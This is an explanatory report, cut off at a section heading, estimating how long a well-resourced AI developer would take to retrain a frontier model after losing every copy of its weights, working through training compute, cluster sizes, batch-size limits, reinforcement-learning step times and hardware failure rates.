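# How long losing its trained model weights would delay a well-resourced AI project

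## What is lost and what survives when a model's weights are destroyed

A large AI model, such as the ones behind ChatGPT or Claude, is a very long list of numbers, called weights, together with a fairly short program that does arithmetic with them. Training sets the weights, at great expense, and they hold nearly everything that separates a capable model from a useless one. The same program run with the wrong weights produces noise. Developers store the weights as files, which someone can copy, steal or destroy.

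Researchers have studied the theft of model weights more than their destruction. No published study directly measures how long a leading developer would need to recover if it lost every copy of its weights but kept some or all of its staff, computers, code and data. Any estimate therefore has to rely on evidence gathered for other purposes.

The question became strategically important in 2025, when Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed that states could deter one another from seeking AI dominance by threatening sabotage. They called the idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. Critics reply that sabotage only delays a project, as attacks on nuclear programmes are often said to do. The threat's deterrent effect would then depend largely on whether the delay is closer to weeks or to years.

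### How a frontier model is made

A frontier model matches or beats the most capable models of its time. To make one, workers first collect text, images and other data, largely from the internet. They then filter out junk and duplicates and cut the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

The next stage is pre-training, in which the model tries to predict what follows in the data, and an algorithm adjusts the weights after each batch to make the next predictions slightly better. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The result is a base model, which has learned a great deal but makes a poor assistant.

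Post-training turns the base model into something people can use. Developers first train it further on examples of good answers. They then apply reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts tasks and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. The scores may reflect human preferences or come from an automatic check, such as whether a piece of code runs. A task bundled with such a check is called an RL environment. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes post-training as moderately compute-intensive and highly labour-intensive, and attributes a growing share of recent capability gains to it. Developers alternate between post-training and testing until the model meets their specifications.

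Engineers count the computation in FLOP, single arithmetic operations. A common rule of thumb, which *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) uses to compare models, puts pre-training at about six operations per weight per token:

FLOP ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of training tokens

Training a model with 32 billion weights on 5.5 trillion tokens takes about 10^24 FLOP. The time this takes depends on how many chips the developer has, their peak speed, and the share of that speed the run achieves.

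*Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) describes training as a sequence of phases, each starting from the weights that the previous phase produced. (Midtraining is a shorter phase, on more specialised data, between pretraining and posttraining.) A developer with no weights at all therefore has to start again at the first phase, with random weights, and can't go straight to the short later ones.

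### What each stage leaves behind

During a training run, the software regularly saves a checkpoint, a state from which training can resume. If the run crashes, the developer loses only the work done since the last checkpoint. *SwaFlow* (2026), for example, saved a checkpoint every 20 billion tokens while training its language models, and its public release includes 386 of them, from any of which an outsider can continue training. But every checkpoint contains a full copy of the weights at that moment, along with the extra numbers that the training algorithm needs to resume, so a developer that has lost every copy of its weights has lost its checkpoints too.

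Much of what went into building the model would survive, though. The best public inventory of these materials comes from the Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit that publishes its models along with everything used to build them. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) released a pool of 9 trillion cleaned tokens and the mixture of about 6 trillion that they drew from it for pre-training. They also released the smaller datasets for later phases, the software for training, removing duplicates and testing, the logs of the runs, and the intermediate checkpoints. Apart from the checkpoints and the models themselves, this is roughly what a careful developer would still have after losing its weights.

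The most valuable surviving item is the recipe: the code, settings, data mixture and order of stages needed to repeat a run. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) gives an example, with configurations, mixtures, code and test procedures for a model trained in six stages. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) sets the goal of letting outsiders retrace every stage from released material. But these projects exist partly so that outsiders can repeat the work, and a company racing to ship a product may keep worse records, or better ones that stay private.

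Outsiders can't look up what a developer would have left after losing a model's weights. *What Carries Forward?* (2026) examined 41 sets of published information about models and found that only two met its standard for reporting the computation used in the final training run, and only two met its standard for reporting how long development took. Of the 27 entries for open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, none gave access to the training code needed to make those weights again.

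A training recipe is also harder to lose than a set of weights. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a study of how to keep AI methods secret, points out that one recipe can exist simultaneously as code, as internal documents and as knowledge in its developers' heads. The study treats this as a problem because it makes leaks harder to prevent, but it helps a developer trying to recover, who may lose one copy and still have the others. Memory is a limited backup, though. Some of the insights the study describes fit into a brief conversation, while others are training pipelines of tens of thousands of lines of code, too long for anyone to remember.

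Text that the lost models generated also survives wherever someone stored it, and it can be used for distillation. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* describes distillation as training a smaller model to mimic a larger one by using the larger one's outputs. The new model is often smaller but need not be. A destroyed model can't produce new outputs, but a project can still train on the stored ones and on outputs from other companies' models, which are still running.

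### The premise: no copy left anywhere

The loss in question is total. Every copy of every model and checkpoint that the developer owned is gone: the flagship, its unreleased successor, half-finished runs, older models, and the small models that filter data or grade answers. So are the copies that cloud partners held. An encrypted file that nobody can unlock counts as gone. Other organisations' models are untouched. (A developer that had once released a model of its own for download would fall outside the premise for that model, since strangers would still have it.)

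Losing every copy of a model's weights is an extreme case, because weights tend to be in many places at once. RAND, an American research institute, counted at least five environments where they need protection. Fierce Network's *Model weights are the heart of AI's intelligence* lists these as training, research, internal use, public access through an online interface, and installations on customers' premises. Partners may hold copies too. In October 2023 OpenAI wrote that it did not distribute the weights of its unreleased models outside the company and its partner Microsoft, according to VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights*.

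If even one overlooked copy of the weights survives, most of the delay disappears, and further copies make little difference. Weight files run to terabytes, but AI Frontiers calls copying them trivial for anyone with unrestricted access, and two terabytes cross a ten-gigabit network link in under half an hour. An old copy is nearly as useful as a current one. If last month's checkpoint survives, the developer has lost a month of training. If only last year's model survives, the developer still has a starting point, a teacher for the new model and a working tool. Any estimate that assumes total loss will therefore overstate the delay from most real incidents.

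Some security advice makes total loss more plausible. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) recommends centralising all copies on a limited number of guarded and monitored systems. Level 2 of its five levels of protection allows for untracked copies that researchers may have made, provided the same rules cover them. By level 3, employees cannot make extra copies on their own, and at most 20 people have the power to make any. Level 5 ranks security well above keeping the system available, and it rules out any backup way of recovering a lost encryption key, so the data would be "lost forever" if the key were lost.

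These measures make sense against theft, which is what RAND set out to study; it explicitly left availability out of scope. But a forgotten copy on a researcher's server, a liability in that analysis, would let a developer recover the weights after a wipe. Preventing theft and keeping weights recoverable can be compatible at level 4, which allows several isolated stores, each with its own copy, and doesn't require them to be in the same building. The main conflict is at level 5, where the rule on keys sacrifices recoverability for secrecy.

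### Adding up the delay

RAND also notes in passing that someone without access to a model's weights could still reproduce them, given the computing power, the data and the algorithms. For the original developer, the question is how long that takes. The rebuild delay is the time from losing all weights to having a model as capable as the best one lost. The new model needn't be identical, and it won't be, since small differences in hardware and timing are enough to send a repeated run to different numbers. The delay breaks down like this:

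rebuild delay = time to make systems trustworthy + pre-training + post-training + testing + time to recreate missing inputs − time saved by working in parallel

Before committing a huge cluster to a run lasting weeks, a developer has to know that the surviving machines, code and data are sound. At level 3, RAND recommends keeping a read-only reference copy of all security-relevant software and comparing the working copies against it. A developer that did the same for its training code could check that code far more quickly.

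In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger and colleagues report that their 32-billion-weight reasoning model took about 56 days from the start of training to evaluation, on a cluster of 1,024 chips. Pre-training and the two short phases after it took about 47 days, and post-training took about nine. Both figures include much of the testing. The team then let its best RL run continue for another 21 days, which produced a stronger model. A team that lost everything at that point would need about 77 days to match the stronger model by repeating the same steps in sequence.

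The 56 days mostly reflect applying a finished recipe, which the team had worked out on models of 7 billion weights or fewer. If the recipe were lost too, the time needed to develop it would have to be added. On the other hand, the team spent part of the nine days trying out settings, including four candidate learning rates (the size of each adjustment to the weights) at one stage. A team that still had its logs would know which settings had worked best, but it might have to check again because the best settings depend on the base model, and the rebuilt base model would be slightly different. These figures also do not apply to a frontier developer, whose models and clusters are both far larger.

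The last term in the sum, parallel work, can be large. Suppose a developer needs 40 days to rewrite some lost software, and pre-training takes 47. If the software is for post-training, engineers can rewrite it while pre-training runs, and the loss adds nothing to the delay. If it is for pre-training, the chips sit idle until it is rewritten, and the loss adds all 40 days. Pre-training and post-training of the same model can't overlap, because post-training starts from the pre-trained weights.

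### Five cases

How much the project has to recreate depends on what else it lost along with the weights. Five cases cover the range, each adding one loss to those in the case before it.

| What is lost | What survives | What the latest loss adds |
|---|---|---|
| Weights alone | Data, code, staff, computers | Checking systems, then repeating training and testing |
| Weights and stored training data | Code, staff, computers | Collecting, cleaning and regenerating data |
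| Weights, data and code | Staff, computers | Rewriting software and finding the settings again |
| Weights, data, code and key staff | Remaining staff, computers | Recruiting, and relearning what the missing people knew |
| All of these and the computers | Remaining staff, money, suppliers | Buying or renting chips and somewhere to run them |

A developer may be able to replace its stored pre-training data if they are lost. RAND observes that training data often come from public sources or commercial sellers, and a developer can go back to both. For *SwaFlow*, whose corpus is public, anyone can regenerate the data behind any training step with the released code. Post-training data are harder to replace. People wrote or labelled some of them by hand, and models generated others. If those models were the developer's own, they were lost too. The developer would have to pay for the labelling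 again, and either use someone else's model or wait until it had rebuilt its own before it could make more synthetic data.

If the code is destroyed too, the engineers who wrote it can rewrite it, presumably faster than the first time, and fragments will turn up on laptops and in old messages. Losing key staff would remove much of that advantage. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues argue that a stolen recipe is useful only to someone with the computing power, data and engineering talent to carry it out. The same is true of a recipe that its owner saved. The remaining staff would lack tacit knowledge, the know-how that people gain through practice and that documents don't fully capture.

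If a developer also loses its computers, the delay depends on chip supply, construction and electric power as well as on what the developer knows. A data centre fire could destroy the chips and weights together but leave the code, data and staff unharmed. The only missing input would then be somewhere to train, and the engineers could check their code and data while they waited for it.

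## Calculating how long the training computation takes to repeat

If its computers survive, a developer can estimate fairly well how long the arithmetic of a repeated training run will take:

time = total FLOP / (number of chips × peak speed × utilization)

A chip's peak speed is the number of operations per second it could perform if it never had to wait for data. Utilization is the share of that speed a run achieves. In 2024, Meta reported utilization of 38 to 43 percent for its largest Llama 3 model, so 40 percent is a reasonable assumption for a well-run cluster.

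A cluster of 100,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP per second, performs 4×10^19 useful operations per second at 40 percent utilization. It finishes a training run of 10^26 FLOP in 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days. At the same utilization, 200,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 2.5×10^15 FLOP per second, finish the run in about 6 days.

The formula can also estimate how much computation a past run used from its chip count and duration. OpenAI trained GPT-4, its 2023 flagship, on around 25,000 Nvidia A100 chips for 90 to 100 days, according to leaked data described in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* An A100 peaks at about 3.1×10^14 FLOP per second. If utilization was about a third, the run took roughly 2×10^25 FLOP. The 200,000-chip cluster above could repeat it in about 30 hours.

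### Current chips and clusters

The two examples correspond to Nvidia's H100, the standard AI chip of 2023 and 2024, and its newer GB200, both doing 16-bit arithmetic. *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), from Epoch AI, a research institute that collects data on AI, lists the H100's peak speed as 1.98×10^15 FLOP per second with 8-bit numbers. Its peak is about half that with more precise 16-bit numbers, and the GB200 is about 2.5 times as fast as the H100. Switching to 8-bit would roughly halve the times, but the coarser rounding can spoil a run, and a developer in a hurry may not want to risk changing a recipe that it knows works.

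Clusters of the second size exist too. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon's Project Rainier campus in Indiana, reportedly built for Anthropic, held about 700,000 of Amazon's Trainium2 chips at the end of 2025. That is equivalent to about 470,000 H100s, and the campus would take about 6 days to perform 10^26 FLOP of 16-bit arithmetic.

By November 2026 the world's largest AI data centre was SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts the capacity of Huawei's Horinger data centre, in Inner Mongolia, at 7 percent of Colossus 2's. At equal utilization, a training run that took a week at Colossus 2 would take about 14 weeks at Horinger, so losing the same weights could delay one project by days and another by months.

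### How large the runs are

Developers usually keep the size of their training runs secret. Anthropic partly lifted that secrecy on December 4, 2026, when its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, published *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), which gives the company's record of how well its models predict text after pre-training. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), Kaplan also wrote that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, including some that set new performance records. That figure covers post-training and RL as well as pre-training, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong post that links to a clarification by Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish.

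For most Claude models, then, 10^26 is an upper limit. But the rebuild delay depends on the best model lost, which may be one of the exceptions or may be unreleased. The Chinese outlet 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports that Anthropic's strongest model in November 2026 was an internal one that scored 186.3 on the company's capability index, against 179.4 for Claude Fable 5.2, the strongest it had released. Anthropic's statement about released models doesn't cover the internal model's size.

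Vladimir Nesov, a LessWrong user who writes detailed estimates of model sizes, guesses that Claude Fable 5.0 took about 3×10^26 FLOP and that Anthropic's next, larger model, whose pre-training the company has postponed to January 2027, will take about 1.5×10^27. Before the disclosure, Nesov had expected a 2027 frontier model to take 6×10^27. That is four times as much computation, but the earlier forecast assumed 8-bit arithmetic and the later one 16-bit. By Nesov's account, Nvidia's Rubin chips are 4.4 times as fast with 8-bit numbers, so the two runs would take about equally long on them. Estimating training time from a FLOP count therefore requires knowing the number format.

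For other developers the evidence is thinner. The first model above 10^26 FLOP was probably Grok-3, which Elon Musk's xAI released in February 2025, according to Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025). The largest known run as of mid-2026 was Grok 4's, which Epoch AI estimates took about 5×10^26 FLOP. A guess in a forum comment, *Since the end of (very weak) training scaling laws*, put the pre-training computation of Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 at 10 to 25 times GPT-4's each, or roughly 2 to 5×10^26 FLOP. Nesov now thinks that Opus 4.5 probably took less than 10^26. If so, the guess was too high by a factor of at least two, and similar guesses about Google and OpenAI should be treated with the same caution.

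They aren't necessarily too high for the same reason, though. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors, although it can't see their data. Another developer might therefore need more computation to train an equally capable model.

| Size of run | What it represents | 100,000 chips of 10^15 FLOP per second | 200,000 chips of 2.5×10^15 FLOP per second |
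|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 FLOP | Upper limit for most Claude models released in 2026 | 29 days | 6 days |
| 3×10^26 FLOP | Outside guess for Claude Fable 5.0 | 87 days | 17 days |
| 5×10^26 FLOP | Outside estimate for Grok 4 | 145 days | 29 days |
| 1.5×10^27 FLOP | Outside guess for Anthropic's next model | 434 days | 87 days |

It's unclear whether these times will grow or shrink. Epoch AI finds that the computation in frontier training runs has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. If that continues, runs will grow about as fast as the clusters, and repeating one will take about as long as it does now. But 机器之心 reports that Kaplan thinks a developer could stay at the frontier without any single run exceeding 10^26 FLOP, because better methods now account for most of the gains. In that case, repeating the computation would take less time every year, since the clusters are still growing.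 Kaplan has better information about Anthropic than anyone outside it, but this is a forecast of what is possible, and the company's next model may well be larger.

### Why bigger batches stop helping

According to the formula, ten times as many chips finish the training in a tenth of the time. This stops being true when the number of chips gets large enough, because training is a sequence of steps, and each step needs the weights that the previous one produced.

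In each training step, the software calculates how every weight should change for each example in a batch of text, then applies the average change. The easiest way to use more chips is to enlarge the batch so that each chip still processes the same number of examples. A larger batch gives a more reliable average, so the model needs fewer steps. But this benefit shrinks as the batch grows, because adding examples to an already reliable average improves it little.

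McCandlish, Kaplan and colleagues (2018), then at OpenAI, described the trade-off in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*. To reach a given level of performance,

(S / S_min − 1) × (E / E_min − 1) = 1

Here S is the number of steps and E is the number of examples processed. S_min is the fewest steps training could take, using very large batches, and E_min is the fewest examples it could take, using very small ones. The critical batch size is E_min / S_min. Training at that batch size takes twice the minimum number of steps and twice the minimum number of examples.

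Suppose a developer training at the critical batch size triples both its chips and its batch. The run needs a third fewer steps, so it takes a third less time, but it uses twice as much computation. With ten times the chips and ten times the batch, the run takes 45 percent less time and uses five and a half times the computation. Adding chips in this way can never cut the time by more than half.

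McCandlish and colleagues proposed estimating the critical batch size from how much the suggested changes vary from example to example, relative to the size of their average. They found that it rises during training as the model improves. In *How Does Critical Batch Size Scale in Pre-training?* (2024), Zhang, Morwani and colleagues trained models of 85 million to 1.2 billion weights and found that the critical batch size grows mainly with the amount of training data and hardly at all with the size of the model. If this holds for models hundreds of times larger, frontier runs should have large critical batch sizes because they use a great deal of data, which would help a developer repeat the training quickly.

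Merrill and colleagues (2025), in *Critical Batch Size Revisited*, measured the critical batch size more directly. They took checkpoints from a run and continued each with several batch sizes to find the size above which larger batches did harm. This critical size was near zero at the start, rose quickly and then levelled off. They then trained a one-billion-weight model, increasing the batch size to match, and it slightly outperformed the original with 43 percent fewer steps. A developer whose first run used smaller batches than necessary could save time in the same way, but one that had already tuned its batch size would gain little and might have to find a new learning rate for a larger batch.

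The technical report on DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open-weight model, gives a maximum batch of about 63 million tokens. Nesov guesses that some of the Claude Opus 4 models use about 450 billion weights for each token and trained on about 60 tokens for each of those weights. Many large models use only part of their weights for any one token, and the rule of six operations per weight per token counts only that part. Such a model would train on 27 trillion tokens, which would take about 7×10^25 FLOP. With DeepSeek-V3's maximum batch size, the run would have about 430,000 steps. On the 200,000-chip cluster, each step would take 0.85 seconds and the run would take about four days. To finish in one day, the cluster would have to complete a step every fifth of a second.

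### How long chips wait for one another

A developer can also keep the batch size the same and divide each step among more chips. This preserves the training recipe, but the chips then spend more of their time exchanging data.

*MoFa* (2025), a method for predicting the speed of pre-training, treats a training step as a mixture of computation and communication. Computation time is the number of operations divided by the speed the chips achieve. Transfer time is the amount of data divided by the network's speed, with a correction factor because networks are slower in larger clusters. Engineers have to estimate that factor because communication is hard to measure accurately at the largest scale. A developer that moved its rerun to a much larger cluster than the original would therefore be unsure of its utilization until it tried.

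Suppose a step takes four seconds of computation, followed by one second of communication. With ten times as many chips, the computation takes 0.4 seconds, but the communication still takes at least one. The step is then at best about 3.6 times as fast, and utilization has fallen by almost two-thirds. Clever scheduling can let much of the communication happen during computation, but only if the computation takes long enough.

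Runs of ordinary length do not yet reach this limit. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024), in *Data movement limits to frontier model training*, calculated that data movement begins to lower utilization significantly in three-month runs above about 10^28 FLOP, a hundred times the size of most Claude runs. But runs that large use larger models and larger batches, which allow the work to be divided among more chips, so a developer couldn't use the same number of chips to finish a 10^26 FLOP run in a day. Finishing a pre-training run of that size in a week looks feasible on the largest clusters, but finishing it in a few hours looks infeasible with current methods.

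### Reinforcement learning has to wait for the slowest attempt

RL has fewer steps than pre-training, but they can be much longer. Each step covers one batch of attempts, their scoring and an update to the weights, and the updated model then makes the next batch. In the simplest version, no update happens until the slowest attempt is over, so

time = number of sequential steps × hours per step

If the longest attempts run to 100,000 tokens and the model writes 50 tokens per second, writing one takes 33 minutes. If the model also spends 17 minutes waiting for its programs to run, and scoring and updating take another 10, each step lasts an hour. A thousand steps then take 1,000 hours, or about 42 days. That is seven times as long as the 200,000-chip cluster would take to perform 10^26 FLOP. More chips would allow more attempts in each step, but they wouldn't make the slowest one much faster,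 since a model writes its tokens one after another.

These inputs are invented because leading developers don't publish theirs, and the result depends heavily on them. At ten minutes per step, the same thousand steps take a week, and at three hours they take four months. According to DeepSeek's 2025 paper in *Nature*, R1-Zero took about 198 hours to complete 10,400 steps, or a little over a minute per step, practising mostly on mathematics and coding problems that it could answer in a single piece of text. Models that learn to carry out long software projects must take far longer. Even for Olmo 3, a much smaller model, the RL extension that Ettinger and colleagues ran lasted 21 days, nearly half as long as all of its pre-training.

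Developers can shorten the wait by stopping attempts that run too long, although the model then gets less practice at long tasks. They can also update the weights while slow attempts are still under way. Fu and colleagues (2025) found that their system for doing this, *AReaL*, was up to 2.77 times as fast as waiting for every attempt, with no loss of performance. However, some of the attempts then come from an older version of the model, and training can become unstable if that version is too old. Developers can also train several copies of a model at the same time, each on a different skill, and then teach a single model to imitate them all, as DeepSeek did for its V3.2 model.

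RL also makes the main formula less reliable. To generate a token, a chip must fetch the model's weights from memory, and it often spends more time fetching than calculating. Utilization can therefore be far lower than in pre-training. Suppose RL makes up a tenth of a 10^26 run. The 200,000-chip cluster would finish that part in 14 hours at 40 percent utilization but would need almost five days at 5 percent, even if no attempt held up the others.

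RL's share of the total has been growing. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) reports that, until about September 2024, developers typically used a hundred times as much computation for pre-training as for post-training. Newer methods then made it worthwhile to use much more computation for post-training. Epoch AI argues that OpenAI based GPT-5 on a smaller model partly because post-training a model the size of GPT-4.5 would have taken too much time or too many chips for experiments. A developer repeating a finished recipe could skip many of those experiments but would still have to go through the steps in order.

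### Moving chips from customers and experiments

Developers normally use only some of their chips to train their next model. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI had the equivalent of 1.74 million H100s, Google DeepMind 1.58 million and Anthropic 1.19 million (with a range of about 840,000 to 1.7 million for Anthropic). In 2025, OpenAI split its computing power roughly evenly between research and serving users. In 2024, most of the research share went to experiments rather than final training runs.

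Those fleets have since grown. Josh You writes in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. At $1.95 per H100-hour, the price Epoch AI uses for Anthropic in 2024, that would rent about 2.3 million H100s for the quarter. The true figure could be lower, since some of the money went on other things, or higher, since newer chips do more work per dollar.

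A company normally has good reasons not to use all its chips for one training run. You told Transformer that tying up about half of OpenAI's chips for three months "would be pretty irresponsible", because the company needed them for customers and experiments. But a developer that had lost all its weights would have no models of its own to serve, so it would give up little by using its customer-facing chips for the rerun. Those chips would otherwise sit idle or run someone else's open-weight model. The developer could also pause most experiments, though that would slow work on the next model.

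Suppose a developer with Anthropic's fleet at the end of 2025 normally has a fifth of it available for a final run. At 40 percent utilization, repeating a run of 10^26 FLOP would take 12 days on that fifth, or two and a half days on the whole fleet if every chip could be used. A run of 1.5×10^27 FLOP would take about six months on a fifth of the fleet, or about five weeks on all of it. Reallocating chips therefore saves the most time for the largest models, but it saves little where the sequential steps of RL take up most of the time.

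The one-fifth is an assumption, because no leading developer publishes a full breakdown of how it uses its chips. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that companies publish one every two weeks. Its invented example assigns 64 percent of computing power to improving capabilities, which includes experiments, data generation and training, and 19 percent to customers. Another 7 percent is idle, mostly as spares, machines under repair and new equipment not yet in use. Some of that would stay idle even in an emergency, because a large training run needs spares.

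The chips also could not all join the same pre-training run. The Indiana campus accounted for only about 40 percent of Anthropic's estimated computing power at the end of 2025. The rest was at other sites, and links between sites carry much less data than the network inside one. The fleet also included chips from Nvidia, Google and Amazon, which need different software. Epoch AI estimates that roughly a tenth of Anthropic's computing power ran Claude for cloud companies' customers, and notes that a developer may be unable to redirect such chips to research.

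Chips that can't help with pre-training may still be useful afterwards, for reinforcement learning. Running a model to attempt tasks is much the same work as running it to answer customers, and separate sites can do it without exchanging much data. While pre-training runs, the project could use these chips to test its post-training software on small models or regenerate lost datasets.

A developer could also rent more computing power. The leading AI companies together probably use less than half of the world's AI computing power, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute (yet)*. But others already use much of the rest, and the developer would have to pay for it after its own sales had collapsed. Extra chips would help most if the developer's own clusters were too small, which is less likely at a leading company than at one of its followers.

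### What the calculation leaves out

The formula assumes that the run starts at once and never stops. Real runs are interrupted, and one failed chip can halt thousands of others. The developer also needs time to check its systems before the run and to test the model afterwards. However, methods may have improved since the original run, which would shorten the retraining because an equally capable model would need fewer FLOP.

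The FLOP figure may leave out work that the developer has to repeat. For example, a larger model may have written training data for a smaller one, and Epoch AI points out that it's unclear whether the smaller model's total should include the larger model's training. Nesov suspects that Claude Opus 4.8 may have learned partly from a larger Claude model. A developer that lost both models would have to retrain the larger one first or find another source for what it contributed. If the larger model took 3×10^26 FLOP and the smaller one 10^26, the 200,000-chip cluster would need 23 days to train both, compared with 6 for the smaller model alone.

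## What the logs of real training runs show about duration and failure

The formula gives the time a run needs if nothing goes wrong. In practice, chips break, training becomes unstable, and developers shelve some of the models they finish. Engineers have published enough logs to estimate fairly precisely how much time breakdowns add, but much less about the runs that ended badly.

### How long runs have lasted

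Epoch AI finds that training runs for notable models have grown 20% longer each year since 2010. Among the largest language models, though, the growth seems to have stopped at about three months. The table gives Epoch AI's figures for five of these models and the time the 200,000-chip cluster from the previous section would need to do the same arithmetic.

| Model | Published | Training computation | Actual duration | Arithmetic on 200,000 newer chips |
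|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM | April 2022 | 2.5×10^24 FLOP | 64 days | 3.5 hours |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1×10^25 FLOP | 95 days | 29 hours |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | December 2023 | 5×10^25 FLOP | 100 days | 2.9 days |
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 3.8×10^25 FLOP | 89 days | 2.2 days |
| Grok 3 | February 2025 | 3.5×10^26 FLOP | 90 days | 20 days |

Grok 3 took about 17 times as much computation as GPT-4 and slightly less time. Developers appear to settle on a run of about three months and then train the largest model that their chips allow in that time. Epoch AI suggests a reason not to go much longer: at some point, waiting for better chips and methods gives a better model than continuing to train. The durations therefore reveal more about planning than about how fast a developer could repeat the work on a newer cluster. (The shortest times in the last column are out of reach in practice,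 because engineers can split a run among only so many chips.)

The saving is smallest for the developer's best model, which matters most. That model is usually its newest, so the developer probably trained it on a cluster similar to its current one. A small cluster can also make a modest run very long. LG's EXAONE 4.0 took 133 days to train, though it used less than 1 percent of Grok 3's computation.

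Some developers publish chip-hours instead of days. DeepSeek's technical report on V3 gives 2.66 million chip-hours for pre-training on 2,048 chips, which is 54 days. *Apertus* (2025), the report on a Swiss open model with 70 billion weights, has the closest thing to a published estimate of how long repeating a run would take. The model's main run used about 6 million chip-hours, or 61 days' work for 4,096 chips, not counting failures, downtime and early performance problems. Having just finished the run, the team estimated that training the model on that many chips would realistically take about 90 days with overheads, nearly 50% longer, even with the production setup already in place.

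Even detailed logs omit some of the time a project takes. *K2-Horizon* (2026), from a team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence in Abu Dhabi, gives a timeline for six models, the largest with 375 billion weights. Post-training the largest model took 13.3 days, of which 4.7 went to reinforcement learning and 8.6 to training on examples. The team kept the reinforcement learning short by training specialist models in parallel and then merging their weights, which took minutes. But the timeline excludes the gaps between stages, when the team prepared data, ran small experiments or waited for chips. These gaps should be shorter if the training has to be repeated, especially if the prepared data survived.

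### What breakdowns cost

In an ordinary training run, every chip needs results from the others, so one broken chip stops them all. Thanks to checkpoints, each failure costs only the time to restart plus, on average, half a checkpoint interval of repeated work. Saving more often reduces the repeated work, but each save takes a little time too. The standard formula for the best compromise is

best interval = √(2 × time to save × average time between failures)

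In *From Detection to Recovery* (2026), Lablup, which makes software for running AI clusters, applied this formula to the training of Solar Open, a Korean model with 102 billion weights, on 504 chips. Saving took about 18 seconds during the main stage, and the run failed about once every 56 hours, so the best interval between saves was 45 minutes. The team saved every two and a quarter hours instead, but saving and repeating lost work together still took only 2.2 percent of the time.

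Over the whole campaign, Lablup counted 23 abnormal stops in 1,294 hours of training. Each stop lost an average of 59 minutes of work, and reloading took about 33 minutes, for a total of roughly 35 hours, or under 3 percent. Restarting could take longer when the first attempt failed. The median downtime was 1.9 hours with automatic retries and 3.3 hours when people restarted the run by hand.

Larger clusters fail more often, but engineers have become better at coping with failures. *GoCkpt* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports that Meta's OPT-175B needed more than 105 restarts in 33 days in 2022, and that its longest unbroken stretch was 2.8 days. Two years later, Llama 3's training on 16,384 chips stopped unexpectedly 419 times in 54 days, about once every three hours. Those 54 days were part of a longer run, which Epoch AI puts at 89 days. Meta still kept effective training time, the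 share of elapsed time in which the run made progress, above 90 percent.

More recent figures are even better. Wan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance*, describe two production runs on 9,600 chips, one lasting three months and the other one month. Their system, ByteRobust, detects faults within seconds, removes suspect machines without waiting for a full diagnosis, and replaces them with spares that are already running. Effective training time reached 97 percent, despite 175 incidents in the longer run and 125 in the shorter one.

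Meta has matched this on a cluster more than three times the size. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) reports 95 to 97 percent for a job on about 32,000 chips. The job had 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day, compared with about 3.8 for Llama 3, assuming eight chips per server for Llama 3.

The time lost to failures rises sharply at 100,000 chips. Salpekar and colleagues estimate that a cluster of that size fails every 18 minutes and takes about 10 minutes to restart, which leaves 44 percent of the time for effective training. That estimate excludes the time spent repeating lost work, which Xie, Chen and colleagues (2026) calculate in *PHOENIX* would average nearly 17 minutes per failure with typical checkpoint intervals.

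Meta divided the cluster into 12 groups, each with a complete copy of the model. When a chip fails, its group restarts and fetches the latest weights from another group, while the other 11 continue training. In a short test on 98,000 chips, losing and restoring one group stalled the whole cluster for about three minutes. The team calculated that this design would raise effective training time to 80 percent.

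The estimate of 18 minutes between failures may be too pessimistic. At the rate Meta observed on 32,000 chips, a cluster of 100,000 would have a failure about every 50 minutes, and Lablup cites an outside estimate of about 30 minutes. With 50 minutes between failures, restarting the whole job after each one would still leave about 80 percent of the time for training, before subtracting the time spent repeating lost work.

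In the earlier calculation, a run of 10^26 FLOP takes 100,000 H100s 29 days without interruptions. With an effective training time of 97 percent it takes 30 days, with 80 percent 36 days, and with 44 percent 66 days. Spreading the run over more chips doesn't greatly change the number of failures, which depends mostly on total chip-hours, but each failure idles more chips. A developer in a hurry would do well to use a system like Meta's or accept a somewhat smaller cluster.

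Reinforcement learning can fail in its own ways because separate programs generate the attempts, score them and update the weights. *Role-Based Fault Tolerance System for LLM RL Post-Training* (2025) describes tests on 128 chips in which researchers deliberately caused a fault every ten training steps. Restarts took about 20 percent of the total time with ByteRobust and less than 5 percent with a system designed for RL. Real faults are much rarer, so restarts should add little to the post-training times given earlier.

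### When the training itself goes off course

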